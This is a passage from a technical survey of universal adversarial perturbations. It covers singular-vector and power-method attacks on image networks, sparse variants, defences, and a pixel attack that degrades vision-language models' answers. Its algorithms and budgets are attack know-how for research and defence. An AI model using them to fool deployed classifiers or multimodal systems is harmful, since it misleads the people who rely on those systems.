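Their criticism of the formula in Moosavi-Dezfooli's doctoral thesis is more serious. The formula projects onto the tangent directions using an unnormalised gradient, which is correct only if the gradient has length 1. Fawzi and colleagues print the same formula but describe it as a projection. If their code performed a true projection, the error does not affect their measurements.

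Paiton and colleagues measured boundary curvature in a ResNet-50 and a WideResNet, a larger image network, both trained on CIFAR-10. For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on up to 50 directions. The boundary curved more strongly within the span of these directions than within random subspaces, which agrees with the 2017 results. However, the average curvature within that span tended to be negative for normally trained networks. Strong curvature and vulnerability therefore occur together even where the boundary does not, on average, bend around the input.

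They also found that each image has many adversarial directions. For the normally trained network, a perturbation of length 0.25 reduced accuracy from 95% to 2% along the first direction and to 10% along the tenth. A single flat boundary cannot explain this, so the later directions must cross the boundary because it curves, or cross the boundaries of other classes.

The experiment uses separate directions for each image, so it does not test whether images share them. The evidence for shared curved directions still comes from the 2017 and 2018 networks.

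### Whether the network classifies with the same directions

Jetley and colleagues studied what the shared directions do in ordinary classification. For each class, they used DeepFool to move images of other classes to the boundary with that class. They averaged the Hessians there and took the eigenvectors of the average, without projecting onto the tangent directions. Steps along the most positively curved directions moved images into the class, and steps along the most negatively curved ones moved images out of it. Steps along the flattest directions had almost no effect.

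Directions tied to particular classes would also explain why universal perturbations tend to send most images to a few dominant labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed this tendency in 2016 but did not explain it.

The main experiment projected images onto a subspace and used the unchanged network to classify the projections. A relatively small number of the most curved directions was often enough to preserve most of the network's accuracy, whether the curvature was positive or negative. The flattest directions preserved much less. Adversarial perturbations from several attacks were concentrated in the subspaces that preserved accuracy.

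Jetley and colleagues then replaced the curved directions with the singular vectors of a matrix of DeepFool perturbations, which is one way to build a gradient subspace, and found the same pattern. Accuracy fell when they projected out the leading vectors by keeping only those with the smallest singular values. They plot these results as curves but do not state the accuracies.

Part of this result is unavoidable, because a direction is useless for both classifying and attacking if moving along it never changes the scores. However, the network also classifies new images correctly using the most vulnerable directions. Training and test accuracies nearly coincided on these directions, so overfitting to quirks of the training set does not explain why the network relies on them.

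The shared curved directions make up only a small part of the difference between images. Fawzi and colleagues measured an alignment of about 0.10 between 200 of these directions and the difference between two randomly chosen images, well below the 0.25 for random noise. If the network relies on components that vary this little in natural images, it has to respond to them strongly, which would explain how a small perturbation can outweigh the rest of the image.

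Jetley and colleagues predict that discarding these directions to gain robustness must also reduce accuracy. They report results for a related defence, which shrinks each image and enlarges it again before classification. Resizing removes fine detail along with some of the vulnerable directions, but it does not specifically target the leading singular vectors. They tested it on 2,000 ImageNet images with AlexNet, an early image network, using DeepFool perturbations computed for the network without the defence.

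| Side of the reduced image, in pixels | Accuracy | Fooling rate at original length | At 2 times the length | At 5 times | At 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no reduction) | 58% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 56% | 33% | 77% | 94% | 98% |
| 150 | 54% | 36% | 58% | 89% | 96% |
| 120 | 52% | 36% | 50% | 83% | 93% |
| 100 | 48% | 42% | 49% | 75% | 88% |

Shrinking the images to 200 pixels as a defence cuts the fooling rate from 100% to 33% and lowers accuracy by 2 points. But the perturbations regain most of their effect when the attacker lengthens them, and even at ten times the original length, they are only about 2% as long as the image. An attacker who knows about the defence does not need the extra length. When Jetley and colleagues confined DeepFool to the directions that survive the shrinking, it was as effective as before.

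Their argument applies to a network whose weights stay fixed. Retraining changes which directions the network uses, and adversarial training gave a better trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness in the experiments of Paiton and colleagues. Clean accuracy was 91% for the adversarially trained network and 95% for the normally trained one. Under perturbations of length 0.25 along each image's closest direction, their accuracies fell to 80% and 2%, respectively. Adversarial training both moved the boundary further from the images and flattened it, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of lower curvature from that of greater distance.

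## One perturbation for all inputs from the top singular vector

The simplest attack based on the gradient matrix uses only its top right singular vector, v₁. The attacker scales v₁ to the budget ε and adds the result to every input. The decomposition does not determine the sign of v₁, so the attacker tries both εv₁ and −εv₁ on a sample of inputs and keeps the one that changes more labels. This takes two extra runs of the classifier per sampled input and no further gradients.

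If the budget limits the change to each pixel to ε, the attacker can scale v₁ until its largest coordinate has magnitude ε, but most pixels then stay far below the limit. The attacker can instead shift every pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of its coordinate in v₁. This perturbation no longer points exactly along v₁, but its component along v₁ is always at least as large as the scaled vector's. For example, if the coordinates of v₁ look like Gaussian noise in ImageNet's 150,528 dimensions and ε = 10, the scaled vector has length about 840, while the sign perturbation has a component of about 3,100 along v₁.

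### What a fixed sign costs

On a two-class linear classifier, adding a fixed vector along v₁ to every input can change predictions for only one of the predicted classes, while choosing the vector's sign for each input can change them for both. If the classifier labels 70% of inputs positive, a fixed vector can change at most 70% of the predictions with one sign and at most 30% with the other.

A theorem by Kamath and colleagues does not account for this difference. Let A(x) be the perturbation that an attack computes for input x, and let λ be the largest eigenvalue of the second-moment matrix of these perturbations, each scaled to length 1. Let c be a number between 0 and 1, and consider a vector along v₁ that is 1/c times as long as the longest A(x). The theorem states that this vector's fooling rate is at most (1 − λ)/(1 − c²) below the original attack's. With λ = 0.9 and c = 0.5, the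 vector is twice as long as the longest A(x), and its fooling rate is at most about 13 percentage points lower than the attack's.

The proof uses the same averaging argument as the theorem on viable subspaces, with k = 1. It shows that for most inputs either adding or subtracting the vector changes the label, but the sign that works depends on the input. For a two-class linear classifier, λ is 1, so the theorem would imply that one fixed vector can change the label of every input, which is false. The bound is valid if the attacker chooses the sign for each input. For a fixed vector, the bound holds at half its value, because the better sign must change the labels of at least half of the inputs that can be changed by either sign.

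The proof also assumes that every point beyond a flat approximation of the boundary has a different label. Kamath and colleagues justify this with the positive curvature reported in 2017. However, Fawzi and colleagues found that the boundary bends slightly away from natural images on average. Where it bends away, some points beyond the flat approximation keep the original label.

Fixing the sign of the perturbation limits the fooling rate much less when there are more classes. Take a linear classifier with C classes and weight vectors w₁, …, w_C. Adding tv to any input raises the score of class j by the same amount, t(wⱼ·v). As t grows, the class with the largest wⱼ·v gets the highest score for every input, so only inputs already in that class keep their label. If the classes are equally common, the highest possible fooling rate is 1 − 1/C, which is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99.9%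 for a thousand. Reversing the sign moves the inputs to the class with the smallest wⱼ·v instead.

Real networks behave somewhat like this illustrative calculation. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from each class to the label that most of its images received after a universal perturbation. The arrows formed separate groups, and most arrows in a group pointed to the same label, although the algorithm does not aim for any particular label. They suggest that these dominant labels occupy large regions of the input space.

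### The iterative algorithm

The usual comparison for a singular-vector attack is the algorithm with which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first found universal perturbations. It requires a sample of images, a budget and a target fooling rate:

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take the next image x. If x + v already has a different label from x, move on to the next image.
3. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra step that changes the label, starting from x + v, and add this step to v.
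4. If v exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest vector within the budget. For an ℓ2 budget, this means shortening v. For an ℓ∞ budget, it means clipping each coordinate.
5. After a pass through the sample, measure the fooling rate. Stop if it has reached the target, and otherwise make another pass.

The attacker does not have to choose a sign at the end, because each step of the algorithm already has one. The algorithm does not look for the shortest universal perturbation, and its result depends on the order of the images. Five orderings gave five perturbations for GoogLeNet, and the cosine between any two was at most 0.1. A network can therefore have many nearly perpendicular universal perturbations, whereas the top singular vector gives only one direction.

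Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 ImageNet training images, about ten per class. The table shows the fooling rates on the 50,000 validation images.

| Network | ℓ2 norm at most 2,000 | Pixel change at most 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

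These rates are within 2.5 points of those on the images used to build the perturbations, so the algorithm hardly overfits at this sample size. With only 500 images, the rate for GoogLeNet was much lower, just over 30%. The two budgets are not equivalent, since a perturbation that changes every pixel by 10 has an ℓ2 norm of about 3,880.

The perturbations also fool networks other than the one they were computed on. With a pixel limit of 10, the fooling rates ranged from 39% to 74%. They were highest between similar networks, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. The VGG-16 perturbation transferred best overall and fooled every other network on at least 55% of images. An attacker can therefore compute a perturbation on one network and use it against another without computing gradients on the target.

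### A singular vector from 64 images

Kamath and colleagues claim that their singular vectors, computed from less than 0.2% of the ImageNet validation set, achieve fooling rates comparable to those of the iterative algorithm. However, in this comparison they run the iterative algorithm on only the 64 images they use to compute the singular vectors. The table compares the iterative algorithm's fooling rates with those of the top singular vector of the loss gradients.

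| ℓ2 norm | Method | VGG16 | VGG19 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Singular vector | 12% | 13% | 10% |
| 18 | Iterative | 11% | 11% | 9% |
| 32 | Singular vector | 19% | 21% | 16% |
| 32 | Iterative | 20% | 19% | 16% |
| 64 | Singular vector | 34% | 38% | 28% |
| 64 | Iterative | 36% | 31% | 28% |

The two methods do about equally well with 64 images, and the singular vector is simpler to compute. But neither comes close to the 82% to 90% that the iterative algorithm achieved with 10,000 images and an ℓ2 budget of 2,000. A larger sample might not improve the singular vector's results, since Kamath and colleagues found no improvement with 1,024 images.

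The norms are on different scales. Kamath and colleagues report an average image norm of 450 and pixel values between 0 and 1. An image of 150,528 such values cannot have a norm above 388, so they must have measured the norm after the networks' usual preprocessing, which subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation. With the standard ImageNet values for both, norms of 18 and 32 correspond to about 1,000 and 1,800 on the original scale of 0 to 255. The middle pair of rows is therefore the fairest comparison with the budget of 2,000, and there the singular vector fools the networks on 16% to 21% of images.

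The claim therefore holds when both methods use 64 images, but not against the iterative algorithm's published results. Kamath and colleagues also list a stronger attack based on hidden layers, which fools the same networks on 44% to 60% of images with a pixel limit of 10.

The theorem on sample size helps explain why a few images are enough to find v₁. The sample's second-moment matrix is an average of independent matrices, one for each unit gradient, so the random errors in any single direction tend to cancel as the sample grows. The error must be small in all directions at once, but the probability of a large error falls exponentially with the sample size, so the required sample grows only with the logarithm of d.

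The second step of the proof uses the error in the matrix to bound the error in v₁. By the Davis–Kahan theorem, the sine of the angle between the true and estimated top eigenvectors is at most twice the matrix error divided by the gap between the two largest eigenvalues. The attacker can tolerate a small angle, because two unit vectors that differ by a vector of length 0.1 still have a cosine of 0.995.

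*On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* gives a similar bound with explicit constants. For N unit gradients in d dimensions and a gap of Δ between the two largest eigenvalues, the sine of the angle is, with probability at least 1 − η, no more than

(4√2/Δ)√(log(4d/η)/N).

With Δ = 0.5, η = 0.05 and d = 150,528, guaranteeing a sine of at most 0.1 takes about 209,000 gradients. With 64 gradients, the bound is above 1, so it gives no guarantee.

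### Letting the sign and size vary

*Universal Adversarial Directions* (Choi and Farnia, 2022) fixes only the direction of the perturbation. The attacker adds τδ to each input x, where δ is a unit vector shared by all inputs and τ is a number between −ε and ε chosen separately for each input. In the terms used earlier, this is a subspace attack with k = 1.

Their formulation shows why singular vectors suit this attacker. Let g be the loss gradient at an input. To first order, adding τδ raises the loss by τ(δ·g). Choi and Farnia replace the hard limit on τ with a penalty of μτ²/2, where μ is a positive constant. The best choice is then τ = (δ·g)/μ, and the gain after subtracting the penalty is

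(δ·g)²/(2μ).

Averaged over the inputs, this gain is largest when δ is the right singular vector with the largest singular value of the matrix of unnormalised loss gradients. If the loss gradient has a Lipschitz constant L smaller than μ, the true gain lies between (δ·g)²/(2(μ + L)) and (δ·g)²/(2(μ − L)). This vector also maximises each bound's average over the inputs.

The square appears because the attacker chooses the sign of τ to match that of δ·g. If the attacker must use the same τ for every input, the average gain is, to first order, τ times the average of δ·g, which is largest when δ points along the mean gradient. The mean gradient can be very different from the singular vector, because if loss gradients w and −w are equally common, they cancel in the mean but not in the singular vector.

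*On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* derives the same direction, again for an attacker who chooses the size and sign for each input, but then treats the result as a single shift for all received signals. This shift worked better than a universal perturbation from gradient ascent in all 16 comparisons at signal-to-noise ratios of 4 and 5 decibels, though some differences were small. For example, before any perturbation, a transformer-based decoder called CrossMPT made an error in about one of every 1,500 blocks at 5 decibels. Random noise raised this to one in 1,200, gradient ascent to one in 200 and the singular-vector method to one in 160.

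Choi and Farnia measured how much varying τ helps attacks on image networks. They limited perturbations to 10% of the average image norm and compared three attacks: a universal direction with τ chosen for each image, the same direction with τ fixed at its maximum, and a universal perturbation from gradient ascent. The table shows fooling rates on ImageNet.

| Network | τ chosen for each image | τ fixed | Gradient ascent |
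|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 96.7% | 93.6% | 71.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.8% | 92.2% | 56.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 90.0% | 87.2% | 67.9% |
| CaffeNet | 96.3% | 92.6% | 76.9% |
| VGG-19 | 94.6% | 92.2% | 79.8% |
| EfficientNet-V2-S | 95.2% | 92.7% | 78.8% |

Choosing τ for each image adds only 2 to 4 points, as expected with 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10, the fixed vector fooled a DenseNet-121 on 87.8% of images and reduced its accuracy to 12.1%. Giving every image the same label would produce a fooling rate of about 90% and an accuracy of about 10%. Choosing τ for each image fooled this network slightly less often, on 86.9% of images. The best τ for each image cannot do worse than a fixed τ, so the search evidently missed some perturbations that would have changed the label.

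These fooling rates are far higher than those of Kamath and colleagues, although both attacks use the top singular vector of loss gradients. For VGG-19, Choi and Farnia report 92.2% with a fixed vector whose norm is 10% of the average image norm, while Kamath and colleagues report 38% at 14%. Choi and Farnia do not normalise the gradients, and they update their direction batch by batch over the training data instead of decomposing one small matrix. The two papers may also measure image norms on different scales. It is unclear how strong a singular-vector attack is on ImageNet, because no experiment here varies these choices one at a time.

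The universal directions for different ImageNet networks are also more alike than the perturbations from gradient ascent. The cosines between them had absolute values from 0.13 to 0.35, compared with at most 0.01 for gradient ascent. Some of the cosines were negative, so the best sign on one network may be the wrong one on another.

Choi and Farnia's transfer score is equivalent to the ordinary fooling rate, because its numerator counts exactly the images whose label changes. Between different ImageNet networks, the rate ranged from 45% to 80% for universal directions and from 11% to 64% for gradient ascent. Universal directions had the higher rate for every pair of these networks, although their attacker could vary τ and the gradient-ascent attacker could not. On CIFAR-100, gradient ascent transferred better for some pairs.

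### Training against a known direction

A defender who knows a universal perturbation δ can cancel it. If the network's first layer computes Wx + c, replacing c with c − Wδ gives the network the same output on x + δ as it previously had on x. Choi and Farnia use this idea to analyse a game in which the attacker first chooses a perturbation and the defender then chooses a classifier. If the defender can shift any available classifier's input by any vector, every universal perturbation is equally harmless. The game therefore has no equilibrium in which the attacker uses one nonzero perturbation.

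Cancelling the perturbation δ does not make the network more robust. The altered network classifies a clean image x as the original classified x − δ, so it may misclassify clean images, and new universal perturbations will work against it. A useful defence therefore has to train the network on both clean and perturbed images, and its evaluation has to use a perturbation computed after training.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten universal perturbations for VGG-F and trained the network for five more passes through the data, perturbing each image with probability one half. For each perturbed image, they used the smallest multiple of a universal perturbation that fooled the network, because this led to less overfitting than adding the same vector each time.

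After this training, a new universal perturbation fooled VGG-F on 76.2% of validation images, down from 93.7%. The training also slightly raised the network's error rate on clean images. Repeating the procedure raised the fooling rate to 80.0%, and further rounds did not bring it below 76.2%. The trained VGG-F was still almost as vulnerable as an ordinary VGG-19.

*Universal Adversarial Training* treats the defence as a game in which the attacker seeks a perturbation that raises the average loss while the defender trains the network to lower it. The perturbation keeps changing as the network learns, and the training takes only twice as much computation as ordinary training. The paper's attack also finds a universal perturbation 13 times faster than the standard method and reduces the accuracy of several ImageNet networks to below 20%.

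The attacker can add a universal direction to the input, subtract it or leave the input unchanged, so the defender cannot cancel the direction by shifting the input. Choi and Farnia prove that a simplified version of this game, based on the squared projections above, can have an equilibrium in which the attacker always uses the same direction. At an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. If the largest singular value occurs up to r times, the attacker may instead have to mix directions from an r-dimensional subspace.

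The proof assumes that a set of matrices, one for each available classifier, is convex and compact. Choi and Farnia do not show that neural networks satisfy this. The single-direction result also requires the defender's best classifiers to have a unique top singular vector. The networks in their experiments had a unique largest singular value, but they were trained in the ordinary way, not for this game. Minimising the largest singular value tends to lower it until it equals the second largest, so ties are more likely for the defender's best classifiers.

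In the simplified game, the defender minimises the average loss plus a constant times the square of the gradient matrix's largest singular value. Choi and Farnia do not train a network this way. A network can reduce this penalty without moving its decision boundary. For example, if a two-class network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, doubling its scores shrinks the loss gradient by a factor of about 49 but leaves every predicted label unchanged. A penalty on unit gradients of score differences would avoid this problem, because doubling the scores does not change those gradients.

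## Singular vectors of hidden-layer Jacobians

In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) look for the input perturbation that most changes the output of one hidden layer, whereas the attacks described so far start from how the network's final output responds to its input. Khrulkov and Oseledets expect a large change in the hidden layer to carry through the later layers and change the predicted label of most images.

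### Measuring the change in a hidden layer

Suppose a hidden layer computes m numbers, called features, and let h(x) be the vector of these features for input x. The Jacobian J(x) is the m × d matrix of the features' derivatives with respect to the input coordinates, so each row is the input gradient of one feature. For a small perturbation r,

h(x + r) − h(x) ≈ J(x)r.

To find one perturbation for many images, the attacker stacks the Jacobians of b images into a matrix J with bm rows and d columns, then looks for the vector v with ‖v‖_p = 1 that maximizes ‖Jv‖_q. The q-norm ‖z‖_q is the qth root of the sum of all |zᵢ|^q, and ‖z‖_∞ is the largest |zᵢ|. This v is a (p,q)-singular vector of J, and the maximum value of ‖Jv‖_q is the (p,q)-singular value. The attacker multiplies v by ε to scale it to the attack budget.

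The choice of p determines how the attacker measures the perturbation, and q determines how the changes in the features add up. When p and q are both 2, v maximises the Euclidean length of Jv, so it is the top right singular vector of J. If the "layer" is a single number, such as the loss, each image contributes one row, and J is the unnormalised gradient matrix.

FGSM is another special case. With one image, the loss as the layer and p = ∞, the best v is the sign pattern of the loss gradient. (Khrulkov and Oseledets print p = 1 at this point, but that budget limits the sum of all pixel changes, and the best v would then change a single pixel.)

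### The generalised power method

For most choices of p and q, finding the exact (p,q)-singular vector is NP-hard, as Kamath and colleagues point out, so no efficient general algorithm is likely to exist. Khrulkov and Oseledets use an iterative method from 1974 that usually finds a good vector. It needs the function

ψ_r(z) = sign(z)|z|^(r−1),

applied to each coordinate separately, and the number p′ for which 1/p + 1/p′ = 1. The attacker starts with a random v and repeats four steps:

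1. Compute Jv, the estimated change in every feature of every image.
2. Compute the weights u = ψ_q(Jv).
3. Compute g = Jᵀu, a weighted sum of the features' input gradients.
4. Replace v with ψ_{p′}(g), rescaled so that its p-norm is 1.

Apart from the rescaling, the update is v ← ψ_{p′}(Jᵀψ_q(Jv)). When p = q = 2, ψ leaves its input unchanged and the update becomes v ← JᵀJv, the ordinary power method. Each pass then multiplies the component of v along each right singular vector by the square of its singular value, so v gradually aligns with the top right singular vector.

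When the change to each pixel is limited, p is ∞ and p′ is 1, so ψ_{p′} keeps only the signs of g. Each pixel of v is then +1 or −1 wherever g is nonzero, and the finished perturbation changes those pixels by the full budget.

The update never decreases the objective. The vector g is proportional to the gradient of ‖Jv‖_q^q with respect to v, and step 4 picks the allowed vector with the largest dot product with g. Because ‖Jv‖_q^q is convex, it never falls below its tangent at the old v, so its value at the new v is at least as high as at the old v.

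The method can still get stuck at a suboptimal v. For example, with two pixels and four features, let the rows of J be (1, −1), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), with p = ∞ and q = 2. Starting from v = (1, 1), the feature changes are (0, 1, 1, 1) and g is (2, 1). Both entries of g are positive, so v stays at (1, 1), where the squared changes add up to 3, compared with 7 at (1, −1). The ordinary power method moves from the same starting point through the directions (2, 1), (1, 0) and (3, −1) towards the top singular vector.

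### Multiplying by a matrix too large to store

For 64 images and the first pooling layer of VGG-19, the stacked Jacobian J has about 51 million rows and 150,528 columns. Khrulkov and Oseledets estimate that it would take up roughly 30 terabytes. But the power method only needs the products Jv and Jᵀu, which automatic differentiation can compute without forming J.

For one image, J(x)ᵀu is the gradient of u·h(x) with respect to x, with u held constant. The number (J(x)ᵀu)·v is linear in u, so a second differentiation, this time with respect to u, gives J(x)v. For a batch, the attacker stacks the vectors J(x)v and sums the vectors J(x)ᵀu.

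One iteration took about 0.06 seconds per image for the second pooling layer of VGG-19 on the graphics card that Khrulkov and Oseledets used. Computing a perturbation with 32 images and 30 iterations takes about a minute.

### The 64-image result

Khrulkov and Oseledets computed perturbations from 64 ImageNet images, with p = ∞, q = 10 and a pixel limit of 10, and tested them on all 50,000 validation images. For each VGG network, the table gives results for the four layers with reported numbers.

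| Layer | VGG-16: singular value | VGG-16: fooling rate | VGG-19: singular value | VGG-19: fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second pooling layer | 1,166 | 52% | 785 | 60% |
| Block 3, convolution 1 | 2,200 | 39% | 1,275 | 33% |
| Block 3, convolution 2 | 3,147 | 50% | 1,601 | 50% |
| Block 3, convolution 3 | 6,283 | 50% | 3,064 | 52% |

In ResNet50, the first convolution gave the highest fooling rate, 44%. Layers near the input generally worked better than layers near the output. The paper's headline figure of more than 60% applies only to VGG-19, where the rate settled at about 63% with q = 5.

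These perturbations fool networks much more often than the top singular vector of the loss gradients from the same number of images. In experiments by Kamath and colleagues, that vector fooled the same three networks on 28% to 38% of images. The hidden-layer attack fooled them on 44% to 60% at nearly the same ℓ2 norm. Some of the difference may come from the pixel limit, which spreads the change evenly over the image.

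Sixteen images were enough to reach 56% on VGG-19, and larger batches added little. This may be because each image contributes a gradient for every feature in the layer. The second pooling layer has 401,408 features, so 64 images give almost 26 million feature gradients, compared with 64 rows in the gradient matrix. A convolutional layer also applies the same filters at every position, so a single image provides thousands of examples of how each filter responds.

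Khrulkov and Oseledets estimate that the iterative algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needs about 3,000 images to reach a 60% fooling rate. It reached 78% on VGG-19 with 10,000 images.

The perturbations also transfer to other networks. The one for VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images and ResNet50 on 47%, more than those networks' own perturbations did. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that this happens because different networks all learn to detect edges, and a perturbation full of edge-like patterns can disrupt that detection. The perturbation for VGG-19 has such patterns, and several perturbations look like published pictures of what activates early edge-detecting layers, which supports the explanation but does not test it.

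### What q and the singular value mean

The weights in step 2 depend on q. When q is 1, every weight is +1 or −1. When q is 10, a feature that changes twice as much as another has 512 (2⁹) times its weight. On VGG-19, the fooling rate rose with q and peaked at about q = 5, which Khrulkov and Oseledets regard as a smoother substitute for q = ∞.

Setting q = ∞ would probably be a mistake. If p = ∞ as well, the exact solution is the sign pattern of the row of J with the largest sum of absolute values. That row describes one feature in one image. In VGG's second pooling layer, each feature depends on a patch of only 16 × 16 pixels, so the objective would not determine the perturbation outside that patch.

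Khrulkov and Oseledets also ask whether the largest singular value predicts the fooling rate. It does not within a single network, since in both VGG networks the layer with the smallest singular value in the table has the highest fooling rate. Across networks, they find that the two roughly correspond, with singular values generally largest for VGG-19, smaller for VGG-16 and smallest for ResNet50. But VGG-16 has a larger singular value than VGG-19 in all four layers in the table, and its fooling rate is no higher in three of the four.

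The singular value is not a reliable measure of robustness because it depends on the scale of the features. In a ReLU network, doubling one layer's weights and biases and halving the next layer's weights doubles the singular value of the earlier layer without changing the network's outputs. Khrulkov and Oseledets propose a defence that penalises the Jacobians of the early layers during training, but it has the same weakness, and they leave testing it to future work.

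### Feature changes and boundary normals

A hidden-layer perturbation need not point along the boundary normals. Suppose the later layers turn the features into a score s(h(x)). By the chain rule, the score's input gradient is J(x)ᵀ∇s, so adding v changes the score by about

∇s·(J(x)v).

To first order, v changes the score by at most ‖∇s‖ times the length of J(x)v, so a vector that hardly changes the features cannot change the score much. But because the method never uses ∇s, it can choose a vector that changes the features a lot without changing the score. For example, if the features are 10x₁ and x₂ and the score is x₂ − 1, the ordinary top singular vector of the Jacobian points along the first axis, while the boundary normal points along the second. A perturbation of any size along that singular vector leaves the label unchanged.

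Ignoring the later layers also has advantages. The attacker needs neither labels nor a choice of rival class, and features still respond when the network is confident. The method may also suit large perturbations better. Changing every pixel by 10 moves an image nearly 80 times the typical distance to the boundary estimated earlier for CaffeNet. At that range, the normal to the nearest boundary may be a poor guide to the image's final label.

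Attacked images often receive their new label with low confidence, which fits this picture of general disruption. For instance, ResNet50 classified one image as mashed potato with 94% probability before the attack and as a stole with 22% probability after it. When Khrulkov and Oseledets gradually increased the perturbation on another image, the two highest probabilities became roughly equal. They interpret the low probabilities as a sign that images move away from the decision boundary, but an image whose two highest probabilities are equal lies on a decision boundary.

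Dohmatob and colleagues later present their theorem on the captured share as a justification for the method of Khrulkov and Oseledets, which they describe as taking the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix of the unit output gradients. This description would be correct only if the layer were the output score, p and q were both 2, and every gradient had length 1. In Khrulkov and Oseledets's experiments, the Jacobian's rows are unnormalised gradients of hidden features, p is ∞ and q is usually 10, so the perturbation is not an eigenvector of that matrix. Kamath and colleagues describe the method correctly.

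The theorem and the experiments that Dohmatob and colleagues ran with output gradients are unaffected. But the theorem does not explain why hidden-layer perturbations work, and the 60% fooling rate is not evidence that boundary normals share a few directions.

### Changing only 5% of the pixels

*Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets, 2024) adds a limit on how many pixels the perturbation may change. Its algorithm, truncated power iteration, differs from the power method in one step. After computing g, it keeps the k coordinates with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero.

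Keeping the k largest coordinates of g is the best choice for that step. If the perturbation may be nonzero only on a set S of coordinates, its largest possible dot product with g is the p′-norm of g restricted to S, which is greatest when S consists of those k coordinates. The algorithm can also keep or discard whole square patches. It tends to converge only from a good starting point, so it begins with a larger k and gradually reduces it.

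Kuvshinova and colleagues computed each perturbation from 256 ImageNet images, used 5,000 others to choose the layer, q and patch size, and tested on the rest. The sparse perturbations changed 5% of the pixels by up to the full pixel range. The dense perturbations, made with Khrulkov and Oseledets's method, changed every pixel by up to 10/255 of the range.

| Network | Sparse: fooling rate | Dense: fooling rate |
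|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | 95% | 36% |
| ResNet101 | 95% | 50% |
| WideResNet101 | 94% | 36% |
| DenseNet161 | 89% | 34% |
| InceptionV3 | 85% | 28% |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 53% | 26% |
| DeiT (vision transformer) | 43% | 31% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 37% | 34% |
| EfficientNetB3 | 15% | 13% |

The sparse attack exceeds 50% on six of the nine networks, but its perturbations have a much larger ℓ2 norm than the dense attack's. Changing 2,509 coordinates, the number selected for most 224 × 224 images, by the full range gives an ℓ2 norm of at least 50, while changing all 150,528 by 10/255 gives about 15. For four of the networks, Kuvshinova and colleagues also found that the sparse attack needs to change between 0.27% and 0.56% of pixels to match the dense one. At that point, the ℓ2 norms of the two perturbations are within a factor of two of each other. Most of the sparse attack's advantage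 therefore seems to come from the larger ℓ2 norm of its perturbations.

The older, dense method fooled none of the newer networks on more than about 50% of images, even after a search over layers and values of q. Lower values of q worked better for most networks, and q = 1 was best for the sparse attack on all nine, so the preference for q = 5 may be specific to VGG-19. Early layers were again the most effective. For the ViT, the perturbation formed an almost regular grid along the edges of the network's image patches.

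The sparse perturbations transfer well to some networks and badly to others. The perturbation computed for the ViT fooled the three ResNets in the table on 95% to 98% of images, but the ViT itself on only 53%. No perturbation from another network fooled EfficientNetB3 on more than 15% of images. Random changes of the same size to 5% of the pixels would be a useful control, since some networks may be sensitive to any scattered extreme pixels.

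A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, removes isolated extreme values. With a 3 × 3 window, it reduced the fooling rate for EfficientNetB0 from 37% to 17%. For DenseNet161, the rate rose from 89% to 95%.

### Steering towards the directions a layer suppresses

The vision-language attack of Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues also uses singular vectors inside a network, but for nearly the opposite purpose. Vision-language models represent an image and a text prompt as a sequence of vectors, one for each image patch or piece of text, and multiply them by weight matrices. A right singular vector of a weight matrix W is a direction in the space of these vectors, not a pattern of pixels, and it is the same for every image. If its singular value is close to zero, multiplying a vector by W almost erases the vector's component in that direction.

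The attack changes the pixels so that the internal vectors turn towards these bottom singular vectors. For each selected matrix, it maximises the captured share, computed with the incoming internal vectors instead of gradients and the bottom singular vectors instead of the top ones. A second term, whose weight the attacker tunes, rewards differences between the internal vectors of the clean and attacked images.

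A small example shows why the whole vector has to turn. Suppose W multiplies the first coordinate by 1 and the second by 0.001. Adding 0.1 to the second coordinate of (1, 0) changes the output by only 0.0001. Turning the vector to (0, 1) removes the original signal in the first coordinate and shrinks the output from length 1 to 0.001. Khrulkov and Oseledets instead look for perturbations that the network amplifies. The two mechanisms can work together, since a tiny change to the pixels can turn an internal vector this far only if the earlier layers amplify that change.

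Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each of 100 ImageNet images, with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.002 to 0.005 and 1,000 gradient steps. They asked three models what each image showed before and after the attack, and measured how similar the two answers were. On Qwen2.5-VL, a wording-similarity score fell 30% to 98% more, in relative terms, than under the best competing attack. The extra drop was at most 19% on LLaVA-1.5 and 3% on Gemma 3.

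On Qwen2.5-VL, steering towards the top singular vectors did much less damage than steering towards the bottom ones. An existing attack that does not use singular vectors also turned the internal vectors towards the bottom directions in some layers, though not in the attention layers. Both results support the proposed mechanism.

The comparison between models gives it less support. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues say the effect on Qwen2.5-VL is large because it has the highest proportion of directions with singular values near zero. But by their counts, 28% of the matrices in LLaVA-1.5 have singular values below 0.001, compared with 25% in Qwen2.5-VL. Gemma 3 has the lowest proportion, 12%, and showed the least extra damage, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

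## Searching a gradient subspace separately for each input

A fixed vector has to work on every input. An attacker who searches the gradient subspace again for each input can mix its directions differently each time. The perturbation is then

r = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α_kv_k,

and only the k coefficients α₁, …, α_k change from one input to the next.

### With access to gradients

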